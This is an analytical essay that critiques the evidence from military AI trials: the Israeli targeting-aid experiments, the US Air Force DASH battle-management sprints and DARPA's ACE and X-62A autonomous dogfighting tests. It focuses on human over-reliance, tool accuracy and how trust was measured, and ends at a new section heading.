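Identifying an aircraft from three features is very different from deciding whether to bomb a building. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to that decision (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used for targeting, and tested how it affected the decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They report strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

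Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. He says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

The study's participants belonged to an army that was using this kind of software in a war, and they outnumbered the cadets by more than eight to one, which are both clear strengths. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions any recommendation that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, an outline of the project by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, doesn't mention one either. It describes an experimental survey in which military personnel assess intelligence from either AI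 or human analysts, to learn which source they defer to more.

An experiment in which every recommendation is correct can measure willingness to approve strikes, but not over-reliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 officers see a proposed strike from an AI system and another 100 see the same proposal from a human analyst. Fifty approve the AI's proposal and 65 approve the analyst's. Whether these approval rates show over-reliance depends on the target. If it is a rocket depot, distrust of the AI prevented 15 correct approvals. If it is a school, distrust prevented 15 wrong approvals, but 50 officers approved the attack because a machine had recommended it.

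The example also shows how officers could prefer human advice and still over-rely on machines. They could trust a machine far more than it deserves and trust human analysts even more. In an experiment that only compared the two sources, this would look like algorithm aversion.

It might not be aversion in the usual sense, either, because the published summaries don't report how accurate the AI or the human officers were. If participants believed that human analysts were better at identifying targets, as they were in the US Army's evaluations of Maven, it was reasonable to prefer them. It is also reasonable to be more cautious when many bystanders might die, but that doesn't explain why participants applied the extra caution mainly to the machine.

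The effect of more information is just as hard to interpret. The abstract describes it as reducing aversion and encouraging more thoughtful evaluation. But more detail could make people approve bad proposals more readily as well as good ones, and only an experiment that includes some bad proposals can show whether people are evaluating more thoughtfully or just approving more. A reader commented under Schneier's post that the detail, three pieces of source data for each scenario, appeared only in the second experiment. If so, the researchers were comparing two separate experiments, and another difference between them might have contributed to the result.

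According to the same comment, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. An approval rate on its own is therefore a poor measure of trust in a machine, because it also reflects people's attitudes to striking. Random assignment should balance these attitudes between the AI and human groups, so they do not undermine the comparison.

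Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), a conjoint experiment in the US military, deals with attitudes more directly. In a conjoint experiment, people judge descriptions whose features vary at random, and the researcher estimates how much each feature changes their judgement. An officer might read about two systems, only one of which needs human approval for each strike, and say which is more trustworthy. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work, together with an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow, as showing that military people can trust AI in theory while holding conservative views about its proper use and oversight. This can help an army decide what to buy, but the officer in the example never receives a recommendation, so the method cannot show whether officers would follow a wrong one.

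### Why Skitka's students followed more

Across these experiments, people gave little extra weight to advice for coming from a machine. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one, while the matched civilians did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Israeli personnel preferred human advice. In the full public sample, people followed a human most when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but preferred the AI when testing was described as still under way. If soldiers at war accept too many machine recommendations, it is probably not mainly because they are in awe of computers.

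But the students in Skitka's 1990s flight simulation followed about two thirds of their aid's wrong directives, even though they had reliable instruments to check. That is three to four times the rate for the civilians who classified aircraft and about eight times the rate for the cadets.

Differences between the people could explain some of this, but differences between the tasks seem more important. Skitka's students had other work to do at the same time, and did not have to give their own answer first. In the aircraft experiments, participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of it. People may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given, but an analyst who opens a list of targets that software has already labelled has not yet given one.

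The aids also differed greatly in accuracy. Skitka's was nearly always right, so the students had many chances to see it succeed. The aircraft adviser was wrong half the time, and its users got no feedback, so they could not learn how accurate it was. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The critics' argument about machines that are usually right predicts the same.

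The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey and had never used the adviser before. Their caution might last through several months with a system that is right 98% of the time, or it might fade as they check its answers and rarely find a mistake. To find out, researchers would have to let soldiers get used to an accurate machine before it gave them a wrong answer, and keep them busy enough that checking took time away from other tasks.

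## What did the US Air Force's planning experiments measure?

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas in which serving personnel solved simulated combat problems with and without AI tools. Unlike in the aircraft-identification studies, most participants directed aircraft for a living, the organisers kept them very busy, and the software made its own mistakes rather than giving wrong answers that researchers had generated at random. The Air Force has since published figures on how fast the tools produced plans and how many of those plans would work, but not on how often the people using the tools accepted unworkable plans.

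### Two weeks to write the software

The series is called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The team behind the Advanced Battle Management System, an Air Force programme to modernise command and control, led the series, and the 805th Combat Training Squadron from Nellis Air Force Base hosted it. The tasks come from a model that Colonel Jonathan Zall developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to *battle management*, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during an operation.

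Each experiment covered one of those 13 decisions. In DASH-1, in April, participants had to work out what could be done with an object of interest, such as striking it or, if it was friendly, resupplying it. In DASH-2, in July, they had to find the best available weapon for an already identified target. In DASH-3, in September, they had to produce whole courses of action. A plan for a bomber, for example, might need a route, refuelling, reconnaissance and a way to suppress air defences.

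Software companies sent four teams of programmers to DASH-1 and six to each of the other experiments, and the squadron entered its own team. In the two weeks of DASH-2, the programmers watched battle managers work without AI, wrote tools to help them, and tried the tools out in 45-minute simulations. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, which draws on a visit to the event, describes programmers sitting next to battle managers and improving the software from their comments. This is a sensible way to develop software quickly, but the people who tried the finished tools had helped to shape them and probably knew their weak points better than an ordinary crew would.

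### Seven times faster, with no more errors

In DASH-1, US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. The official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reported that average decision time dropped sevenfold, and that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the organising team, said that the software's errors were "on par with human error".

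Every crew used the software second, after practising on the same kind of problem. Practice could explain part of the sevenfold gain, but hardly all of it. Starting half the crews with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice.

A more serious difficulty is that the decision time is for people and software working together, but the error figure is for the software's answers. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force presented the result as more decisions with no loss of quality. To show that, it would need the error rate of the decisions people made with the software's help, which it has not published. That rate could be lower than the rate for people or software alone, if they caught each other's mistakes, or the same as the software's, if people accepted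 all its answers.

At the same error rate, whoever offers more solutions also offers more bad ones. Suppose a human staff offers 10 solutions, of which 8 are valid, and the software offers 30, of which 24 are valid. Both are wrong 20% of the time, but the staff has produced two bad solutions and the software six.

### The press release and the general

*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley, September 2025), the official release on DASH-2, gave an enthusiastic account of the experiment. A few days later, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the organising team, was more cautious when speaking to reporters. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* both report his remarks.

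| | Official release | General Claude |
|---|---|---|
| **Time the software took** | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds |
| **Time humans took** | No figure | About 16 minutes |
| **Number of options** | 30 times as many as human teams | 10, against 3 from humans |
| **Quality** | Accuracy on par with humans | Not all plans viable; errors subtle |
| **Role for people** | Faster, better-informed decisions | Making sure that every plan would work |

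The figures for speed and quantity are hard to reconcile. Breaking Defense used the general's numbers to calculate a 400-fold difference in speed, since humans took 320 seconds per plan and the software took 0.8. Comparing the time for each whole batch gives a 120-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the organising team, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times faster, and one battle manager at the experiment said the process took about 10 minutes without it. Ohlund's figure might include the time someone needed to read the options and choose one, but the Air Force hasn't explained how it calculated any of these figures. The software was much faster in every comparison, and there is little reason to doubt that.

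The statements about quality sound contradictory but needn't be. General Claude did not say that the software made more mistakes than people, only that some of its plans wouldn't work. If human staffs also produced plans that wouldn't work, the software could match their accuracy and still be unreliable. According to the release, one company's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. (The release puts this in the conditional, so the company had apparently not tried the improved version.)

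General Claude's example of a subtle error was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The same plan might have been good on a clear day, so it would look normal to anyone who didn't think about the clouds. Breaking Defense notes that correcting such a mistake takes more expertise than correcting an obvious one. Claude attributed the errors to the two-week limit, which left no time to build in all the checks, and said that a system for real use would take longer to write. Until then, people would have to check the plans.

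### Six thousand plans in an hour

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of one tool's solutions were valid and that a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. (The Air Force has not said whether the company with the 70% figure was one of these two.) Of 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid, and checking all 6,000 would take 50 hours. A command centre would need 50 people doing nothing else to keep up with one tool. Raising the share of valid solutions to 90% would reduce the invalid ones to 600, but checking would still take 50 hours because nobody would know in advance which ones were invalid.

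No crew would work like this. A battle manager needs only one good answer to each problem, and many of the 300 options are probably small variations on each other. According to Ohlund, the tools also ranked their options by how well they suited the commander's intent and the changing situation. One person could check the top three options for each of 20 problems in half an hour, at 30 seconds each. Even if a proper check took five minutes, five people could finish in an hour.

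This reply is largely right, and 50 hours is better understood as the time needed to check everything than as a forecast of anyone's workload. But the reply depends on how the mistakes are distributed. If each of the top three options had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only 2.7% of the time. The Air Force's figures suggest that the mistakes were not independent. If one change would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%, at least two thirds of that tool's wrong answers must have had the same cause. Software that ignores clouds, for example, might put infrared weapons in all three top places.

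A shared cause can also make checking easier. Once a battle manager notices the trouble with clouds, it takes only a few seconds to reject every infrared option for the rest of the day. Until then, looking at three options gives little more protection than looking at one. Ranking also risks omission errors, since the best option might be in 40th place.

### The best of seven tools

DASH-3 produced the most impressive figures of the series. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools could produce plans in less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. American, Canadian and British personnel typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

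The 97% is the score of the best of the seven tools, and the Air Force could not know which tool that would be until it had the scores. A tool can come first partly by luck, in which case its score exaggerates how good it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven equally good tools each produce a valid plan 85% of the time, and that judges score 30 plans from each. The top score will average about 93%, and in roughly three out of ten such contests it will be at least 29 out of 30, or 97%. Luck would matter much less if the judges scored hundreds of plans from each tool, but the Air Force has not published how many they scored or how the other six tools did.

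A buyer can reasonably pick the best tool and ignore the rest, but should then test it again on new problems. A fairer comparison would also match the best tool with the best human crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

Luck is unlikely to explain most of a 49-percentage-point gap. Ohlund offered other explanations in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The humans and the software both started with about 20 pages of documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers and their chances of defeating particular targets. The humans often forgot or misremembered this material under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use.

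The problems were also outside the participants' normal training. They had to protect a disabled navy ship, for instance, and investigate a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of what the participants normally used, and the organisers deliberately put the participants under stress. The 48% therefore doesn't measure how well an experienced staff plans an ordinary air strike. Ohlund wanted the stress to be realistic, and a real war would bring unfamiliar problems too. But it might also bring messy data that no company had had time to prepare, which would probably hurt the software's performance more than the people's.

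DASH-3 may also not have penalised tools for recommending infrared weapons under cloud, the problem General Claude had raised about DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays.

The Air Force decided which plans were viable. Its officers are well qualified to do this, but the Air Force also had an interest in the tools' success, and it has not published the criteria or said whether the judges knew which plans came from software. If the judges compared the plans with the same 20 pages that the participants had received, a tool that followed those pages exactly would score well even where the pages were wrong. Similarly, a plan to strike the school at Minab would have looked valid to anyone who checked it against the target database. Zall told DefenseScoop, "We're not professional scientists,"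 though he said they were trying to apply the scientific method.

### Could the operators have caught a bad plan?

Taken at face value, the DASH-3 results cast doubt on General Claude's remedy, which was for people to make sure that the software's plans would work. The people in DASH-3 produced workable plans less than half the time. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, but someone who knows nothing about electronic warfare will struggle to do either.

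Checkers also have to get better as the software does. Suppose a checker judges plans correctly 80% of the time, whether they are good or bad. If a tool is right 70% of the time and produces 100 plans, the checker rejects 24 of the 30 bad plans and 14 of the 70 good ones, so most of the rejections are correct. If the tool is right 97% of the time, the same checker rejects two or three bad plans and about 19 good ones. The check might still be worthwhile, because rejecting a good plan does little harm when there are nine others to choose from. But a crew that keeps hearing that its objections were wrong will probably stop raising them, even though the tool is still wrong 3% of the time.

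We have only anecdotes about how people in Las Vegas responded to bad plans. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, so the participants noticed some mistakes. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. She had evidently looked at them closely enough to see that they needed more work.

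Nguyen also said that the experience made her trust the system more, and Henley presents growing trust as one of the successes of DASH-3. It would be a success if the participants had at first trusted the tools less than their accuracy justified, but no published figures compare the participants' trust with the tools' accuracy. According to DefenseScoop, the DASH-2 tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. This may not be an advantage either, because in the research on explanations, they made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

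The Air Force could probably find out more with little extra work. Its judges had already decided whether the plans they scored were viable, so it would only need to record which plan the operators chose for each problem. If a tool's top-ranked plans were viable 70% of the time and the plans that operators chose with its help were viable 95% of the time, the operators were correcting most of its mistakes. If their choices were also viable only 70% of the time, their review had not improved accuracy. Planting errors in advance would allow a more controlled test of commission errors, but even this comparison would be more informative than anything published so far.

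Some of the data may exist. During DASH-2, the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, recorded operators' performance, their workload and how they worked with the tools. The Air Force does not appear to have published a technical report on any of the three experiments.

### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in a two-week experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes tools from different companies that worked in sequence. One proposed what to do about a target, another matched weapons to the proposal, and a third built the full course of action.

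Mistakes can accumulate in a chain like this. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final plan is right only 73% of the time. With three tools as good as the DASH-3 winner, it would be right 91% of the time. But if software made all 13 battle-management decisions with 97% accuracy at each, only about two thirds of the results would be free of mistakes, unless somebody caught the errors between steps.

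The organisers of MASH asked participants to act as "expert evaluators" and find faults in the software's reasoning, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This helps improve the software but is less useful for studying reliance, because people told to look for mistakes will be more alert than a crew with a job to finish.

One participant, Captain Adam Sochia, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task, and that with the tool they could now do five or six in the same time. This comparison again mixes the effect of the software with that of a week's practice. Even so, about ten minutes per task leaves much more time for checking than one would expect with a tool that answers in eight seconds. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data analysis was still going on, and the early trends he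 described concerned speed and the number of viable options.

Another DASH, on how to position and supply forces, followed in July. A contract notice, Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026), offered companies up to $36,000 each and required them to submit technical reports, though not necessarily for publication. In the official release on the event, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, Henley mentions software that measured each trial as it happened but gives no figures for accuracy or for mistakes that operators caught.

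Ohlund said in the same release that the Air Force was moving on to "complex, ambiguous problems" with no perfect answer. These problems are closer to what a staff would face in war, but competent judges might disagree about whether a given plan is good. That would make it harder to distinguish an operator who trusted the software too much from one who made a defensible choice.

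## How is autonomy tested in simulators and on ranges?

Software that flies a fighter can kill people the first time it fails, so engineers test it in stages. They start with a simulation, then connect the software to real hardware on the ground, then fly it with a safety pilot aboard. If it passes these stages, an ordinary squadron tries it in an operational test.

The pilots in these trials rely on the software by leaving it in control and reject it by taking over, whereas the planners in Las Vegas get a list of options to accept or reject. Over-reliance here means leaving the software in control when the pilot ought to take over.

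DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has taken its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme through several of these stages. ACE began in 2019 and uses dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighter aircraft, as its test problem. It is a useful case because DARPA also paid researchers to measure how much pilots trusted the software.

### What each stage adds

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated or missing | Who relies on the machine |
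|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The autonomy software | Aircraft, air, opponent | Usually nobody |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the computers and controls | Air, forces on the aircraft, opponent | Usually nobody |
| Flight with a safety pilot | Also the aircraft and the air | Weapons, often the opponent | Test pilots |
| Operational test | Also the ordinary crew | An enemy trying to kill them | Its intended users |

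In simulation, testers can run one scenario 1,000 times and study how the software's decisions vary, according to an officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *VENOM F-16s Getting Closer to First Flight*. If the software makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 300 runs, 1,000 runs have a 96% chance of exposing it, while 21 flights have a chance of about 7%. But a simulator can only expose mistakes that occur under the conditions it models, so if the programmers left out turbulence, the runs won't show how the software handles it.

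*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects the software to the computers and controls it will use, while a simulator models everything else. It can expose a slow processor or a misread signal. Engineers on VENOM, a programme that grew out of ACE and fits autonomy to ordinary F-16s, ran such tests in an F-16 flight simulator. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, they wanted to ensure the software could not exceed its limits, whatever commands it received.

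Flight tests expose the aircraft to real air and real forces, but each trial costs much more than a simulated one, and safety rules keep the aircraft out of the most dangerous situations. The person aboard is also an expert whose main job is to watch the software. Only operational tests include the people who would use the system in war, and a system that passes them can still fail in the field.

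### AlphaDogfight

ACE's forerunner was a competition held entirely in simulation. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran it for DARPA. Eight teams built *agents*, programs that control an aircraft, to fight one-on-one with guns.

The laboratory's own best agents used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward or penalty, and learns which actions bring the highest total reward. Each new version trained against a pool of its predecessors and joined the pool once it won often enough. Training against a mixture of opponents makes an agent less likely to learn a trick that beats only one of them.

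In August 2020, the agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's in the final by 16 kills to 4. It then fought a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign "Banger", and won 5–0. Most of its kills came at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet. In the fifth fight, Banger avoided being shot down early by manoeuvring aggressively, but still lost.

The agent had what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information". It received the other aircraft's exact position and motion, even when a real pilot would have lost sight of it. The organisers tried to be fair to Banger by giving him a virtual-reality headset that showed matching information, such as distance, closing speed and relative altitude, along with an enlarged image of the enemy. He still had to read these displays, whereas the agent received the values directly. Even a fair contest on these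 terms would have been unrealistic, because neither side would have such complete information in a real dogfight.

The agent also had little reason to be careful. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the ACE programme manager, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the simulation had no rules on how "not to break the airplane". Defense News (2024) reported that the agents had not yet learned the training rules that pilots follow in practice combat. Heron's winning tactic was an aggressive gun attack from the front, which is much more attractive when the only penalty for a collision is the loss of a point.

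Five fights are also a small sample. An agent with only a 55% chance of beating Banger in each fight would still win five in a row about once in 20 attempts. These limits make the 5–0 score a poor estimate of how the same agent would do in the air, but the fights still answered DARPA's original question, which was whether an agent could learn close-range combat at all.

### A real jet and an imaginary enemy

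DARPA skipped a planned next phase on small uncrewed aircraft, saving a year or more, and moved the agents straight to the X-62A (VISTA), a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, ACE agents flew it against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). A safety pilot was aboard.

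Mixed trials like these are called *live, virtual and constructive*. "Live" means real people in real equipment, "virtual" means real people in simulators, and "constructive" means simulated people in simulated equipment, both controlled by a computer. The agent on the X-62A manoeuvred the real jet in response to data about a simulated opponent. A simulation could then use the jet's real position to move the opponent and work out whether a shot would have hit.

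Flying a real aircraft against a simulated opponent tests how the agent flies in real air without any danger of hitting the opponent, and testers can repeat the same attack as often as they like. But the agent doesn't have to find the opponent, and effects such as sun glare hide the opponent only if somebody has programmed them.

Hefron reported no major problems in the first flights, though the results differed somewhat from the simulations, as he had expected. One of the developers, Shield AI, gives an example in Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots noticed that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, so they suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training, and the company says that precision and safety improved in later flights. (Shield AI sells this technology, but here it is at least describing a fault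 in its own product.)

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Engineers loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft and sometimes updated the software after take-off.

This is a good way to improve a system quickly, but it makes the flights harder to combine as evidence. If engineers have changed the software repeatedly since September, a safe flight in December is weaker evidence about the September version. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a takeover would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a takeover rate of one flight in eight.

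### Against a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. It flew defensively at first and later attacked, in some cases nose to nose. Kohler's Air Force release says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Shield AI says an engagement could be stopped if an aircraft breached a minimum altitude or a minimum distance from other aircraft.

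Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between AI agents. They could disengage the AI without relying on the AI itself, and according to Kohler, they never had to during the dogfights.

The release doesn't specify whether 1,200 miles per hour was the jets' closing speed. If it was, they covered the last 2,000 feet in little more than a second, and a safety pilot could hardly have noticed a wrong turn, decided to intervene and moved the aircraft in time. The pilots had to decide before the pass began whether to trust the agent, much as the user of an autonomous weapon does before switching it on.

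Officials declined to say how often the AI won, and Hefron cited classification. He told reporters the purpose was to show that the team could test these agents safely. An observer can judge that without knowing the win rate. But a squadron deciding whether to rely on such an agent in combat would need the win rate, the number of fights and the starting positions.

The flights also ran ahead of the mathematics. A programme update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) says that the team developed its test methods "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning methods that would prove that software always stays within stated limits. One partial answer is to put a simpler program between the agent and the controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights of such a system, which uses *control barrier functions*. In simplified form, a rule for altitude might be

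$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $h$ is the aircraft's height above a safety floor, $\dot h$ is how fast that height is changing, and engineers choose the constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 5,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 500 feet per second, one 500 feet above it may descend at 50, and one at the floor may not descend at all. The program lets a command through if it obeys the rule and otherwise substitutes a nearby command that does.

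In September 2024 the guardrail system passed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A, including some in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. This gives pilots good reason to trust that an aircraft will stay above its minimum altitude, but no reason to trust the AI agent's tactics. Someone who has watched the guardrails work a dozen times may start to trust the tactics too.

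### Measuring pilots' trust

DARPA, as quoted by DeMay and colleagues, says that ACE "seeks to increase trust in combat autonomy". More trust helps only if pilots trust the autonomy too little, and the researchers who measured trust were more careful about this than DARPA was in its description.

Much of the work took place at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, in two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors in the cockpit. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots monitor an autonomous agent in nine live dogfight scenarios while managing the wider mission as a second task. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, mental workload and performance on the second task.

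The researchers identified three possible signs of trust that they could measure during the flight: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how often the pilot looked back to check on it, and how hard the pilot was working. The pilots' own reports of their trust supported these signs, though stated trust is a weak check on behaviour. A pilot who looks away from the autonomy may also be overwhelmed by the second job rather than confident in the autonomy.

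According to *Automating Flight Control*, a trade article, the AI in the L-29 generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. If so, and if the pilots knew it, some of the trust they showed may have been in the safety pilot rather than the AI.

Highland and colleagues measured trust but did not compare it with the agent's true reliability. They write that future work had to sort that trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, which covers the programme's first phase, likewise describes comparing trust with the autonomy's abilities as the next step.

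Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, sets out what the comparison would need. SoarTech, the company that led the first phase, borrowed a definition with three quantities: $P_{auto}$, the probability that the agent succeeds at a task; $P_{man}$, the probability that the pilot would succeed alone; and $P_{trust}$, the pilot's own estimate of $P_{auto}$. A pilot over-trusts the agent when

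$$P_{trust} > P_{man} > P_{auto}$$

and under-trusts it when both inequalities run the other way. If the agent would win 60% of fights from a given position, the pilot would win 70%, and the pilot thinks the agent would win 80%, that is over-trust. A pilot who put the agent's chances at 65% would also be overestimating it, but would still rightly take over. The definition therefore catches mistaken beliefs that lead to a wrong choice of who flies. It leaves out what else the pilot could be doing, which matters because the point of the autonomy is to free the pilot for other work.

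SoarTech designed a helmet display that would show $P_{auto}$, an estimated chance of winning (for example, 75% in the next 30 seconds), and tried it with pilots in virtual reality. Taylor reports that this estimate was difficult to compute and useful only if reliable. Each fight produces one result, so checking a figure of 75% takes many fights from similar positions, and only a simulator can supply those cheaply. Any errors in the simulator would then carry over into the figure. Taylor also points out that calibrating pilots' trust must sometimes mean telling them to trust the system less, which fits awkwardly with a programme meant to raise trust.

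DARPA continued the work in January 2023 with a trust event in simulators. It planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year, but does not appear to have published results from either. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*, reports that two of Iowa's L-29s went to Edwards Air Force Base in 2024 for a related project.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. The experiment took place during live combat manoeuvres, with agents that only appeared to be in control. With the aid, pilots performed better, had less workload and trusted the autonomy more. The first two are real benefits, but the extra trust could be either calibration or complacency, because the reported results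 don't include how often pilots caught an agent's mistakes with and without the aid. An aid like this can also lead to omission errors, in which pilots miss a problem because the aid didn't direct their attention to it.

### The flights of 2025 and 2026

After the dogfight tests, the X-62A was used in a project called Have Remy, in which students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, they varied the simulations at random, hoping that real conditions would fall within the range the agents had practised. The best agents progressed to more realistic simulators, and at least five were used in about half a dozen live flights in autumn 2025. In flight, the crew chose an agent on a tablet and pressed "go", and the agent dodged a simulated missile.

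The agents mostly flew as expected, but one banked right and pushed the nose down in order to turn left, lifting the crew out of their seats. A pilot who sees this has to decide quickly whether it is a clever manoeuvre or a fault. Never taking over would be reckless, but taking over every time would discard whatever the agent had learned beyond ordinary tactics. In Have Remy the crew took over at the end of every run, whether the agent had escaped, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, so the number of takeovers would be a poor measure of trust.

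A test pilot's paper, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), noted that VISTA did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. In April 2026, a project called HAVE HEAT gave the aircraft live data from an infrared sensor, which an agent used to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the agents made 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights. The company does not say how many attempts failed, or that the T-38 tried to escape or deceive the sensor. HAVE HEAT therefore addressed the lack of real-world sensors, but the other two gaps probably remain.

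VENOM moves the work to more ordinary aircraft. The programme has six modified F-16s, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). They first flew in June 2026, and in July an AI agent took control of one after a human pilot had handled the take-off. Developmental and operational testers are working on VENOM together, which should bring in operational experience earlier, but a trial of an experimental aircraft supervised by a pilot is still very different from a squadron using a finished system. In DARPA (2026), Brigadier General James Valpiani says that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in real war. Patrick Highland, who led the Iowa trust study, is his successor in charge of the next phase.

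The Air Force eventually wants uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, which would make the pilot's job quite different. Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) describes a trial in which a battle manager in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which then worked together, using simulated weapons, to defeat two mock enemies. A battle manager in another aircraft can't feel an odd manoeuvre or grab the stick, so eye movements and takeovers in a shared cockpit may be a poor guide to how a battle manager would rely on the AI.

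### When nobody touches the switch

A test flight in which no one takes over is evidence that the aircraft can fly safely. Instruments record its height, speed and distance from other aircraft, so engineers can check whether it stayed within its limits without relying on the crew's impressions. Enough such flights with the same software, against the same kinds of opponent, would justify confidence that it can fly safely in those conditions. The 2023 flights showed that machine-learning software could control a fighter close to a crewed aircraft without its safety pilots having to intervene.

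The same flight shows almost nothing about over-reliance, because the pilot may never have had a reason to take over. An alert pilot and one who had stopped watching would both leave the switch alone if the agent made no mistakes. If all nine of Highland's pilots flew all nine scenarios, there were 81 runs. An agent that made a dangerous mistake once in 50 runs would have made one or two in the whole study, far too few to tell careful pilots from careless ones. As agents improve, these mistakes become rarer, and pilots have fewer chances to show whether they would notice them.

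## Why can a system pass on the range and fail in the field?

The X-62A's flights without a takeover are good evidence about how it flies in the conditions of those flights. The *external validity* of a trial is how far its result holds outside the trial. In war, the weather and terrain may be different, an opponent may look for weaknesses, real targets may be rarer, and the system may have to work with unfamiliar equipment and crews. A system can therefore fail in the field even if its testers were honest and measured everything correctly.

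### A missile from another angle

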